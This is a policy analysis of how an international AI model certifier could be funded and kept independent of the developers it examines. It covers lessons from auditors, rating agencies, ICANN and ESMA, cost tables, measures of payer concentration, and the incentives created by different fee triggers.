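The comparison includes only one agency that charges investors, though, so it can't separate the effect of that arrangement from the effects of Egan-Jones's other characteristics. Egan-Jones may also have made S&P stricter. According to a CFA Institute research summary (2014), S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones began covering the same companies. If Egan-Jones did make S&P stricter, comparing the two agencies' current ratings would understate the benefit of an examiner that issuers don't pay.

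Investors who pay for ratings also have an interest in the result. Fazeli's draft paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2020) found that the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. A generous rating helps investors who want to hold such bonds without the extra capital that regulators require for low-rated ones. In 2013, the SEC raised concerns about conflicts of interest at investor-paid agencies, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018).

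Governments with their own developers to protect can also put pressure on an AI certifier, so refusing developers' money would remove only one source of pressure.

### What carries over to a sole certifier

The auditors and rating agencies in these studies had to compete for clients, which can lower standards. A plant in Gujarat could replace a strict auditor, and an issuer could move its business from S&P to Fitch. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch became a serious third competitor, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. The timing doesn't prove that Fitch caused the decline. By contrast, the quality of S&P's ratings improved after the arrival of Egan-Jones, which did not compete for issuers' fees.

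If governments required certification from a sole international certifier, a developer that disliked a finding could not hire a more lenient one. But the certifier's total revenue might still depend on developers. A developer could stop submitting models, dispute its bills or persuade its government to leave the scheme. Developers could also lobby together to keep the certifier's budget small.

The Gujarat experiment is therefore more relevant to current American plans than to a sole certifier. Under the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord, developers would choose and pay private examiners, much as the plants did. Assigning examiners at random would address that problem directly. Developers can't shop around when there is only one certifier, so a sole certifier would gain less from the Gujarat reforms, though nobody can say how much less. It could still benefit from re-checks, staff pay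 tied to accuracy and a fee high enough to cover a proper examination, because its staff might cut corners or try to please developers even without competitors.

Findings would be harder to re-check for AI than for pollution in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet a week or two later. A second team of AI examiners could repeat a test of whether a model helps people break into computer systems, and might catch a misreported result. But examiners also have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, and two honest teams could disagree about that. Credit ratings can eventually be checked against whether borrowers repay, but a certifier that wrongly approved a dangerous model might not find out for years.

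Some of the results on credit ratings apply to AI certification better than others. Efing and Hau attribute the favours they found to the threat that an issuer would leave for another agency, so their 41 percent figure is weak evidence about a sole certifier. Their finding about complicated deals is still a bad sign, because they think outsiders find it harder to detect favours in such deals, and very few outsiders could check an examination of a frontier model.

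Herpfer and Maturana's result is more relevant, because it concerns how an agency treats a client it already has. A certifier would be in a similar position when deciding whether to withdraw a certificate from a model already on sale. The developer could lose far more than the few hundred thousand dollars a year at stake in a typical downgrade. But the agencies' clients could still leave later, so part of the reluctance to downgrade Herpfer and Maturana found might disappear if clients had no other agency to go to.

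A certifier would find it hard to avoid long relationships with developers, since it would examine the same few every year. Mählmann suggests that firms learn over time how to game the information they give an agency. A developer could game a monopoly certifier just as well, perhaps by learning which tests to expect. The certifier could more easily avoid the problem with Indian agencies' other services by selling developers only examinations.

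Bank supervision provides some evidence on leniency when the examined company can't choose its examiner. By law, American federal and state supervisors take turns examining some banks at fixed intervals. Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* reports that federal supervisors downgraded these banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Seru attributes the difference to the supervisors' institutional design and incentives. The comparison shows that removing the choice of examiner isn't enough to end leniency, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fees, so it doesn't show that they cause the leniency that remains.

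A monopoly might also do careless work. Ahmed (2014), in *Competition in lending and credit ratings*, modelled a single agency that issuers pay. In the model, the agency produces informative ratings when its best clients might borrow from banks instead of selling rated bonds. If they have no good alternative, the agency has less reason to work at making its ratings informative. Similarly, developers that had to buy a certificate could not punish a certifier for slow or shallow examinations. The most careful developers would lose the most, because their certificates would look the same as everyone else's.

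A certifier paid by developers might still work hard to protect its reputation. Duflo and colleagues think reputation gives examiners better incentives in concentrated markets, even when the companies they examine hire them. But they add that recent American experience shows reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight. A sole international certifier would make the market as concentrated as possible, but no body currently exists to supervise it.

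None of these studies compares a sole examiner paid by industry with a similar one paid by taxpayers. American drug review, in which manufacturers' fees support a single regulator, is a closer match for the certifier. The evidence so far is much stronger against letting developers choose their examiner than against charging them for one they can't choose.

An international examiner might be stricter than a national one. *Supranational supervision* reports that local bank supervisors favored larger banks, and that a central supervisor above the national level ended this favoritism. A certifier might likewise be less protective of American or Chinese developers than their own governments are. But the banks' risk models also became less informative under central supervision. Developers or governments might similarly tell an international AI certifier less than they would tell a national agency.

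## Estimating what the certifier would cost

In 2024 Curl estimated that an international body enforcing AI standards would cost between $50 million and $500 million a year. He based this range on the budgets of existing organisations. It is higher than the budget of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has $10 million a year, and far lower than that of the International Space Station, which costs its members $3 billion. But the top of the range is ten times the bottom, and other bodies' budgets don't show what the certifier would spend the money on. Whoever sets the fees needs to know this, because some costs rise with each model the certifier examines, while others continue even if no developer submits one.

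### A budget built from its parts

The three cases below describe an ordinary year, after the certifier has opened its offices and hired its staff.

In the low case, the certifier mainly certifies countries, as Trager and colleagues propose. It audits national regulators and checks their work by repeating their tests on one model a year from each of eight developers, the number the Center for American Progress names. In the middle case, the certifier itself examines three models a year from each of the eight before release. In the high case, dangerous capabilities have become cheaper to build, so 15 developers submit four models each a year, and the certifier has to pay much more for staff.

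All the quantities and prices are assumptions, and anyone with better figures can substitute them.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 8 | 24 | 60 |
| Technical staff | 60 at $400,000 = $24m | 150 at $600,000 = $90m | 300 at $1m = $300m |
| Other staff | 60 at $200,000 = $12m | 100 at $250,000 = $25m | 200 at $300,000 = $60m |
| Computing for tests | $0.5m per model = $4m | $1m per model = $24m | $1.5m per model = $90m |
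| Secure facilities | 1 at $8m = $8m | 2 at $10m = $20m | 3 at $15m = $45m |
| Site inspections | 20 at $200,000 = $4m | 40 at $250,000 = $10m | 100 at $300,000 = $30m |
| Appeals | 2 at $1m = $2m | 5 at $2m = $10m | 10 at $2.5m = $25m |
| Reserve (10 percent) | $5m | $18m | $55m |
| **Total** | **$59m** | **$197m** | **$605m** |

The staff numbers are based on a team of 15 spending ten weeks on each model. In the middle case, 24 models require 3,600 person-weeks of work a year, enough for about 80 examiners working 45 weeks each. The other 70 technical staff write new tests, re-check results and review developers' security.

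The cost per person includes pension, taxes and equipment as well as salary. It is high because good examiners could work for a developer instead. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a credible evaluator has to hire people who have worked at frontier labs, because very few people elsewhere have their expertise. The low case assumes that enough of them would accept much lower pay to do public service.

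Khan also argues that at a budget of about $100 million a year, computing power for tests is a smaller problem than expert pay and secure computing. Testing a model only means running it, which is much cheaper than training it. The table's estimates are consistent with this, but only because of the assumptions behind them. Raising the cost of each technical employee to $1 million would add $66 million to the middle case, including the reserve, while doubling the computing would add $26 million. Long tests, in which a model works on a task for days, could narrow that gap. Developers could supply the computing for free, as some companies did for METR, but they could withdraw it.

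Secure facilities let examiners work on an unreleased model while protecting it from theft. The middle case includes one in the United States and one in China, because neither government is likely to let its developers' best models leave the country. The facilities' cost is the least certain figure in the table.

Inspectors would visit data centres and offices to check that hardware and security match what developers have declared. The estimated cost per visit, including inspectors' pay, is based on the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). For 2026, the OPCW (2025) budgeted €33.2 million for verification and planned 210 chemical industry inspections. That is about €158,000 per inspection, or $182,000 at $1.15 per euro. This somewhat overstates the cost of a chemical industry inspection, because the €33.2 million also pays for other verification. Data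 centres may cost more to inspect than chemical plants, since the inspectors would need rarer skills.

The appeals line pays for independent panels and outside experts who can repeat the disputed tests, since a developer that lost a certificate would hire good lawyers to contest the decision. The reserve covers late payments. The OPCW aims to keep a working capital fund of €8 million to €9 million, about a tenth of its yearly budget. An AI certifier could build up a similar reserve in one year and then lower its fees.

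### Comparison with existing bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute does the work most like the certifier's. Its budget is £66 million a year (about $89 million) and it has more than 100 technical staff, which works out to less than $900,000 per technical employee. The middle case comes to $1.3 million per technical employee. Some of the difference is because the Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing and doesn't have to run a secure facility in China or hear appeals. The rest is mostly because the middle case assumes higher pay, which a certifier might not need to offer if it could recruit as well as the Institute does.

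The Institute's budget may soon grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for it in October, worth $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The announcement presents this as a single investment, so it doesn't show how much the Institute will have each year.

The US government spends far less on its own testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) says the draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That money would not cover the audits, which are much of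 the work, because private verifiers would do them and CAISI would only license the verifiers. Congress would also have to appropriate the money each year, and by early December it had not settled its 2027 spending. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a separate bill in June to put CAISI into law.

The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, is easier to compare by staff than by money. It has more than 140 employees, but only a little over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the office added another 38 people as enforcement began in the summer. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph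 (2026) considers the office badly under-resourced and cites a recommendation by the research group Pour Demain that it should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is close to the 150 technical staff in the middle case, though the EU office also supervises many models that are not at the frontier.

More money might not fill the posts quickly. When the AI Office had about 125 staff, it still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. A new certifier would recruit from the same small pool, so its first budgets could be well below the middle case because it couldn't hire enough people.

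The IAEA will spend €171.4 million on nuclear verification in 2026, according to *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). At $1.15 to the euro, that is $197 million, the same as the middle case. The match is a coincidence, since the IAEA monitors far more sites than an AI certifier would but doesn't have to compete with AI companies for inspectors.

The IAEA's budget also reflects what governments are willing to pay. Demand for its services is growing, yet member states froze its regular budget at the 2025 level and rejected a proposal that would have kept up with prices. The freeze took 3.8 percent a year off the proposed budget. Some governments also didn't pay what they owed. *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), complains that €124.2 million was outstanding, nearly a third of the amount due for 2025. A 10 percent reserve would not cover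 a shortfall of that size. These figures help the case for charging developers.

The calculations below assume the certifier costs $200 million a year, which is the middle case rounded up. This figure is illustrative, not a forecast. The actual cost could plausibly be a third as large or three times as large, depending mainly on whether the certifier examines models itself and what it pays its staff. Most results scale in proportion to the budget, so doubling it would double each developer's payment.

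### Why Curl's audit fees fall short

Curl's figure of $10 million a year in audit fees is rounded up from $9 million, which assumes roughly $200,000 from each of 45 companies. That would cover less than a fifth of his lowest cost estimate for such a body, and less than 5 percent of $200 million, though he never expected fees to cover the full cost.

Curl's price of $200,000 is the first assumption that has to change. He based it on a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that AI audits can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In the middle case, $200,000 would pay for one examiner for four months and no computing. Fifteen examiners working for ten weeks would cost about $2 million and the computing another $1 million, so a fee that covered only these direct costs would be $3 million per model, 15 times Curl's price. Large companies already pay similar sums for other kinds of scrutiny. Curl notes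 that publicly traded companies spend an average of $2.2 million on complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. If his 45 companies paid that much for AI audits, they would raise $99 million.

Charging more companies wouldn't solve the problem. At $200,000 each, the certifier would need 1,000 of them, and there aren't 1,000 companies that train frontier models. Even Curl's count of 45 is too high, because it includes every company with the resources to build a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other products can be built on. Khan puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. The certifier could charge companies well behind the frontier, but it would then either examine models that worry few people or collect fees from companies it never examined.

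Higher fees still wouldn't make examinations a good way to pay for everything. At $3 million each, 24 examinations would raise $72 million, leaving $128 million of the illustrative budget unfunded. Most of that would go on costs that hardly depend on the number of models examined, such as secure facilities and the staff who write new tests. The certifier could cover these costs by charging $8.3 million per model. But if a developer then put off a release, the certifier would lose $8.3 million in income and save at most $3 million, probably much less, since it would still be paying its examiners. Fees would work better alongside a levy or government contributions that covered the fixed costs. The OPCW already does something similar. It bills some states for verification, but expects only about €248,000 from them in 2026, or 0.3 percent of its budget, and gets nearly all the rest from assessed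 contributions.

### Whether developers could afford it

The largest developers could easily pay $200 million a year. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company. That implies a turnover above €300 billion, or $200 million about every five hours. The sum is also small compared with capital spending. Curl wrote in 2024 that technology giants planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new AI data centres, and $200 million is 0.1 percent of $200 billion.

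Alphabet is an extreme example, because most of its revenue comes from advertising rather than AI. A better test is a company that only just meets the FRONTIER Act's conditions for independent verification, with $5 billion in yearly revenue and $10 billion of AI spending over three years. If five such companies split the cost equally, each would pay $40 million, or 0.8 percent of its revenue and 1.2 percent of its average yearly AI spending. In the high case, each would pay 2.4 percent of its revenue.

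OpenAI and Anthropic have recently volunteered support that, at face value, exceeds the certifier's illustrative annual budget. HM Treasury reports that they will give a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million (about $268 million) in credits for using their models. However, credits cost a developer less than their face value, and a company may prefer giving them to a laboratory to paying an examiner that could block its next product.

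Smaller developers would find an equal share much harder to pay. At $40 million, it would take most of the revenue of a company that earned $50 million, the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's compliance audits. This is a reason to divide the bill according to size, but it doesn't show that the industry can't afford it.

Developers' willingness to pay is a bigger obstacle than their ability to pay, and it may depend on what happens when the certifier doesn't finish on time. Khan points out that under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation, a developer could release its model without penalty if the government's evaluator missed the deadline. Developers would then have little reason to want a well-funded evaluator, since an underfunded one would miss more deadlines. If developers instead had to wait for a certificate before releasing a model, an underfunded certifier would create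 a queue, and a few weeks' delay could easily cost a large developer more than $40 million. That developer would then have a commercial reason to want the certifier to have enough staff, even if it disliked the certifier's findings.

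## Counting the payers and measuring dependence on them

A certifier could risk offending a developer that paid 1 percent of its budget much more easily than one that paid a third. Its independence therefore depends partly on how many developers pay and how unequal their payments are. At the end of 2026, about a dozen companies are close enough to the frontier to be worth charging, and a few of them are far larger than the rest.

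### Who would pay

The eight developers named by the Center for American Progress are a good starting point for counting the payers. SpaceX, Amazon, China's Alibaba and France's Mistral also train general-purpose models, which brings the total to 12.

Some developers publish very little about their finances. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI told investors its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, after a period of slower growth. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), this was almost three times its revenue a year earlier. Anthropic's growth has slowed, but it hopes to list its shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

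| Developer | Country | Indication of size | More than $5 billion in yearly revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | $10 billion in revenue in one quarter | Yes |
| Anthropic | US | Seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US (parent company) | Alphabet's turnover exceeds €300 billion a year | Yes |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia | US | More than $100 billion in yearly revenue each | Yes |
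| SpaceX | US | More than $10 billion in yearly revenue | Yes |
| Alibaba | China | More than $100 billion in yearly revenue, mostly from shopping | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | China | Unclear | Probably not |
| Mistral | France | Unclear | Probably not |

New York's law on frontier AI sets its revenue threshold at $500 million a year, while the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, in its July version, starts at $5 billion. Nine of the 12 developers are well above both thresholds, so the choice between them matters only for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral.

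The FRONTIER Act's lower tier has a much lower revenue threshold than New York's rule but also a test of AI spending, so the two would cover different companies. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would be in the tier but below New York's threshold. A company with $600 million in revenue and $300 million in AI spending would be above New York's threshold but outside the tier.

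Rep. Trahan's office explains that the bill also counts affiliates, so Google couldn't avoid a tier by moving DeepMind into a separate company with few sales. The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation, which could only shorten the list of payers.

The bill's computing threshold could shorten the list of payers further. Developers rarely publish how much computing they use for training, and an efficient one might stay below the threshold and still build a model worth examining. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, note that DeepSeek and Mistral achieved results comparable to, though not as good as, those of frontier models while spending less. Depending on the rule, the certifier could plausibly have six to 12 payers.

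National totals give a rough idea of how much Chinese developers might pay. Abecassis and colleagues estimated that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and China nearly $100 billion. They also estimated that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent.

### Two measures of dependence

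A payer's dependence share is the fraction of the certifier's yearly income that the payer provides. If a developer pays $20 million of the certifier's $200 million yearly income, its dependence share is 10 percent.

The concentration index is the sum of the squares of all the payers' shares, with each share written as a decimal. Economists measure market concentration in the same way. An index of 1 means that one payer supplies everything, and ten equal payers give an index of 0.1. Squaring gives large payers much more weight, so a 30 percent share adds 0.09 to the index while a 3 percent share adds only 0.0009.

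The ten developers below are invented. They split the illustrative $200 million budget in proportion to their AI revenue, one of several ways to divide it.

| Developer | AI revenue | Payment | Dependence share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (US) | $60bn | $60m | 30% | 0.0900 |
| B (US) | $50bn | $50m | 25% | 0.0625 |
| C (US) | $40bn | $40m | 20% | 0.0400 |
| D (US) | $20bn | $20m | 10% | 0.0100 |
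| E (US) | $10bn | $10m | 5% | 0.0025 |
| F (US) | $8bn | $8m | 4% | 0.0016 |
| G (US) | $5bn | $5m | 2.5% | 0.0006 |
| H (China) | $4bn | $4m | 2% | 0.0004 |
| I (China) | $2bn | $2m | 1% | 0.0001 |
| J (China) | $1bn | $1m | 0.5% | under 0.0001 |
| **Total** | **$200bn** | **$200m** | **100%** | **0.21** |

An index of 0.21 is about what five equal payers would produce. The certifier has ten payers, but the three largest supply 75 percent of its income, and the other seven add little to the index.

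Charging more small companies would hardly reduce the certifier's dependence on its largest payers. If ten start-ups with $500 million in revenue each joined the scheme, the number of payers would double, but A's share of the fees would fall only from 30 to 29 percent and the index from 0.21 to 0.20. A merger between A and B would increase dependence far more, because the combined company would pay 55 percent of the fees and the index would rise to 0.36.

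A higher revenue threshold would have little effect on the index but a large political effect. If only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue paid, six would remain, all American, and the index would be 0.23. The Chinese developers would no longer pay their $7 million, or 3.5 percent of the budget.

Both measures treat developers as independent of each other, which they aren't if one government can stop them all from paying. American developers supply 96.5 percent of the budget in the example. If each country is counted as a single payer, the index is 0.93, so the certifier depends almost entirely on the US government's consent. If the American and Chinese shares instead followed the infrastructure spending that Abecassis and colleagues report, China would pay about a quarter and the country index would be about 0.63. That is still very high, but the certifier would lose a noticeable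 part of its budget if China left.

A certifier should probably publish the index for companies and for countries, since the first can look tolerable when the second is terrible.

### What a large payer can do with its share

A developer might pay late. If A paid its $60 million in monthly instalments of $5 million, a reserve equal to a tenth of the certifier's budget would cover four missed payments. Losing J's fee entirely would hardly affect the certifier.

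A developer can credibly threaten to pay late if doing so costs it nothing, so a legal duty to pay helps only if it comes with a penalty. In July the European Union adopted a fee rule for companies that rate businesses on their environmental and social record. The rule charges interest on late payments (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Interest would discourage a company that delayed to save money, but A could easily afford it if its purpose was to pressure the certifier during an examination. Fines like those in the FRONTIER Act, up to $1 million per violation per day, would be harder to ignore. At that maximum, they would equal A's whole bill after 60 days.

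The certifier could also suspend A's certificate until A paid. If A couldn't sell its models without one, refusing to pay would be foolish, because $60 million is only about nine hours of its revenue. But A might doubt that the certifier would cut off millions of users over an unpaid bill. The threat of having national courts or tax offices collect the debt would be more believable. Under a voluntary scheme, the certifier could make neither threat, and A could just leave.

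A developer that accepts its duty to pay can still contest the amount, and reports of OpenAI's revenue suggest how large such a dispute could be. Its third-quarter revenue implies about $40 billion a year. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion for the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. The last two reports conflict for late September, so their figures can't both measure the same thing. Yearly rates extrapolate from a short period, and companies can choose what to include.

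Suppose B were in the same position. B would owe $42 million if the certifier used $40 billion as its revenue, and $64 million if the certifier used $70 billion. The $22 million difference is more than the bottom five developers pay together.

The EU avoids much of this by basing each year's fees for credit rating agencies on audited turnover from two years before, under a rule reproduced by Eurlexa. An AI certifier could do the same and have fewer disputes. But AI revenue grows so fast that a company could triple in size long before its fees rose to match, while a slower-growing rival paid too much in the meantime.

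Relabelling revenue would be harder to stop. Google and Microsoft build AI into products that also sell for other reasons, so they have much more freedom than OpenAI and Anthropic to decide how much of their revenue counts as AI revenue. If A reclassified a third of its AI revenue as non-AI, its bill would drop from $60 million to $44 million. The others would have to cover the difference, so they would have good reason to complain. Basing fees on the whole group's revenue would end disputes over what counts as AI, but Alibaba would then pay fees on its shopping revenue.

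A developer might also threaten to move its headquarters or training to a country outside the scheme. This threat is weak if every developer that sells in member countries must pay, since the developer could avoid the fee only by giving up those customers as well. It is much stronger if each country charges only the developers based there.

No legal duty can stop a developer from lobbying its government. A company that wanted a weaker certifier could ask for a smaller budget or a higher threshold and present both as savings for the whole industry. Lobbying would work best when developers agreed. It would also be the hardest tactic to spot, because the certifier would still receive every payment in full and on time, but would have too few examiners.

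### ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names. It contracts with registries, which run domain endings such as .com, and with registrars, which sell individual names to the public. Like the proposed certifier, it serves the whole world and gets most of its money from companies it oversees.

ICANN (2026) reports income of $127 million for the nine months to March 2026. Registries paid 57 percent of this in fees and registrars 39 percent. Most of these fees depend on how many names people register or renew, so ICANN's income rises and falls with the market. It received $15 million more than it had budgeted for the period, mainly because of higher sales.

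The registry Verisign pays ICANN far more than any other company does. Verisign's *Commitments and Contingencies* lists the company's registry fees for 2025 as $47.8 million. Domain Incite, a news site about the domain name industry, reports that ICANN expected to receive $161.4 million in the year to June 2026, which puts Verisign's share at roughly 30 percent. The periods don't match exactly, and Verisign's figure includes fees for some registries other than .com.

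ICANN received $150 million in fiscal 2022, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN spends $5 million more than planned in first fiscal half*. Verisign paid $49 million of that for .com and .net alone, about 33 percent of the total. GoDaddy, a registrar, paid over $11.2 million, or about 7.5 percent.

Verisign's share was therefore about the same as A's in the invented example. But ICANN's concentration index was probably only a little above 0.11, about half the certifier's, because thousands of other contracts supplied most of the remaining income. ICANN's *Report of Independent Auditors and Consolidated Financial Statements* lists 1,156 registry endings and 2,656 registrar agreements under contract in June 2023. If ICANN lost Verisign's money, it could probably recover it from its other payers. If the AI certifier lost A, only nine developers would remain, and B and C would have to cover most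 of the loss.

Verisign can't easily use its share of ICANN's funding as a threat. Its contract sets a fee for every .com name, and ICANN can count the names, so Verisign has little room to lower its bill by relabeling. The same contract makes Verisign the sole operator of .com until November 2030, and it has little reason to risk that business over a fee of 26 cents a name. ICANN can also raise registry fees without the registries' consent. It raised them by 3 percent in January 2025, and its standard registry contract lets it decide whether to raise them further for inflation (ICANN 2025).

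The operators of national domain endings, such as .uk and .de, have no duty to pay ICANN. ICANN suggests an amount based on the number of names they manage, but in fiscal 2023 their voluntary contributions came to about $2.2 million, only 1.5 percent of its income.

Even so, Verisign has fought ICANN and benefited. In 2003, ICANN made Verisign suspend Site Finder, a service that sent people who mistyped a .com address to Verisign's own search page. Verisign sued the following year, and the 2006 settlement included a new .com contract that let Verisign raise prices. Verisign used the courts and did not need to withhold fees, so a smaller payer with good lawyers could have tried the same.

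A later episode is more troubling for a certifier. In 2020, ICANN changed the .com contract to allow further price rises, and Verisign promised it $20 million over five years for work on internet security. Critics thought the money looked like a reward. In ICANN's defence, the US Commerce Department had already agreed to the price rises in 2018, and ICANN said it was not a price regulator. But a body that depends on compulsory fees can still refuse gifts from its largest payer, and an AI certifier would be wise to do so.

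ICANN also depends on Verisign for more than income. It pays the company to maintain the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com. A certifier that rented computing power from Google or Microsoft to test models would be in a similar position, and the dependence share would not measure that reliance.

Dependence can also affect an organisation without any threat or favour. The technology site BTW Media calculates that domain-name contracts supply 98.1 percent of ICANN's operating budget for 2026–27. It argues that staff and directors naturally spend more time on the market that pays them than on ICANN's other duties, such as coordinating internet addresses, though it says this doesn't prove misconduct. An AI certifier's staff could similarly come to know the problems of A, B and C very well and neglect a small developer with a dangerous model.

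### The EU's markets authority

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises credit rating agencies in the European Union. It has even fewer large payers than the hypothetical certifier, but it has other sources of funding.

ESMA's *CRA Market Share Report* (2025) gives each agency's share of turnover, based on accounts for 2024. S&P had 50.4 percent, Moody's 29.6 percent and Fitch 11.8 percent. Sixteen small agencies or groups shared the other 8 percent. If ESMA charged exactly in proportion to turnover, the concentration index for these fees would be 0.36, the same as in the invented example if A bought B.

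The rating agencies' fees are a small part of ESMA's income, however. In ESMA's *Budget 2026* (2026), they come to €11.5 million out of €91.6 million, or 12.6 percent. Fees from all the industries ESMA supervises make up about a third of its income, while national authorities in member states pay 38 percent and the EU pays 24 percent. On the same assumption about turnover, S&P supplies about 6 percent of ESMA's income.

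| | Largest company's share of income | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Invented certifier | 30% | 0.21 |
| ICANN, fiscal 2022 | 33% | Slightly above 0.11 |
| ESMA, rating agency fees only | 50% | 0.36 |
| ESMA, whole budget | 6% | At least 0.06 |

ESMA fined Fitch in 2019, Moody's in 2021 and S&P in 2023, all large payers. These fines are evidence that ESMA will act against a large payer. They are weaker evidence that it acts forcefully enough, because they were a few million euros at most, which such companies can easily afford.

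The EU's experience with credit rating agencies also suggests that a certifier shouldn't count on new developers to share the cost of funding it. EU law requires a company that hires two or more rating agencies to consider hiring one with a market share below 10 percent, and to document its decision if it chooses none. Yet 13 of the 16 small agencies or groups lost market share in the latest year, while S&P gained 2.6 percentage points. New AI developers may face even greater obstacles, since they need expensive computing as well as customers.

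The 6 percent figure may make ESMA look safer than it is. Rating agencies' fees are meant to cover the cost of supervising them, including a share of overheads, so if S&P stopped paying, that work could lose about half its funding unless ESMA moved money from elsewhere. An AI certifier with a broad remit could have the same problem. If government contributions paid for its research and its audits of national regulators, A's share of the whole budget might fall to 10 or 15 percent while A still paid 30 percent of the cost of examining models. The certifier should therefore calculate dependence shares separately for the staff who decide on approvals.

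## Choosing what triggers a payment

If a certifier lost money whenever it refused a model, it would have a reason to approve models it had doubts about. How much it lost would depend largely on which event triggers the developer's payment. The main options are the certifier's approval of a model, the developer's application for an examination, the start of a training run, a model's release, and the passing of a year.

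Suppose the certifier needs the illustrative $200 million a year and expects to examine 20 models. If examination fees had to cover the whole budget, each fee would be $10 million. An annual levy could raise the same amount however many models the certifier examined.

| Payment is due when | If the certifier refuses a model | If it delays or orders more tests | How a developer could pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
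| The certifier approves | It loses $10m, or 5% of its budget | It waits for its money and pays for the tests | Present several models as one |
| A developer applies | It loses nothing at once, but 10% next year if the developer submits two fewer models | It keeps the fee and pays for the tests | Present several models as one, or call a new model an update |
| Training starts | It loses nothing, unless it refuses the training run itself | It keeps the fee and pays for the tests | Keep training an old model |
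| A developer releases a model | It loses $10m if release requires a certificate | It waits for its money and pays for the tests | Use the model internally or share it only with partners |
| A year passes | It loses nothing while the developer stays covered | It pays for the tests from a fixed budget | Drop out of the group that has to pay |

### What a refusal costs the certifier

Payment on approval puts the most pressure on the certifier to approve models. Each refusal costs it $10 million, and by then it has already paid its examiners. If it refused four models out of 20, it would lose $40 million. It could raise the price to $12.5 million so that the other 16 covered its budget, but then the next refusal would cost it 6.25 percent of that budget instead of 5 percent. Acting on doubts would also strain its budget, even if it eventually approved the model. Repeating an examination could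 cost up to $3 million and bring in no extra income, and delaying a decision from December to January would move the $10 million fee into the next year's budget. Carbon-credit programmes that charge for each credit they issue have a similar incentive.

If a developer needs a certificate before it can release a model, a fee due on release is no more neutral than a fee due on certification, because refusing the certificate cancels either one. The two differ only where developers can release models without a certificate. The certifier is then paid on release whatever it finds, but it can't prevent the release by refusing a certificate.

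If payment is due on application, the certifier already has its money when it decides, but a refusal could still reduce its future fees. If a developer resented a refusal and submitted two fewer models the next year, the certifier would lose $20 million, twice what the refusal would have cost it under payment on approval. This loss is less certain, though, because a developer that needs certificates to sell its models can't easily stop applying for them.

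An application fee can also reward the certifier for being too strict. If a developer fixes a rejected model and applies again, the certifier collects another $10 million for a model it already knows well. Letting one fee cover the first resubmission would mostly solve this. Billing by the hour would similarly tempt examiners to order unnecessary tests.

A fee due at the start of training is paid months before anyone can test the finished model, so it has little influence on the decision to certify that model. But some certifiers might also approve training runs, as national regulators would in the licensing scheme that Trager and colleagues sketch. Such a certifier would lose the $10 million fee if it refused a run.

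With an annual levy, the certifier doesn't immediately lose income when it refuses a model, and developers can't reduce its income by submitting fewer models. It receives $200 million whether it approves 20 models or none. This works only while developers remain subject to the levy, so who has to pay should depend on something they can't easily change to punish the certifier. For example, the levy could apply to any company that has a frontier model in use, even if only internally, and continue for two years after the company retires its last one.

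The levy's main drawback is that the certifier loses no income by working slowly. It could leave developers waiting for months, whereas a certifier funded by approval fees would run out of money if it never finished an examination. Extra tests would also come out of a fixed budget, so staff might skip them towards the end of the year. Published targets for how long an examination should take would help reduce delays, but could lead staff to skip more tests.

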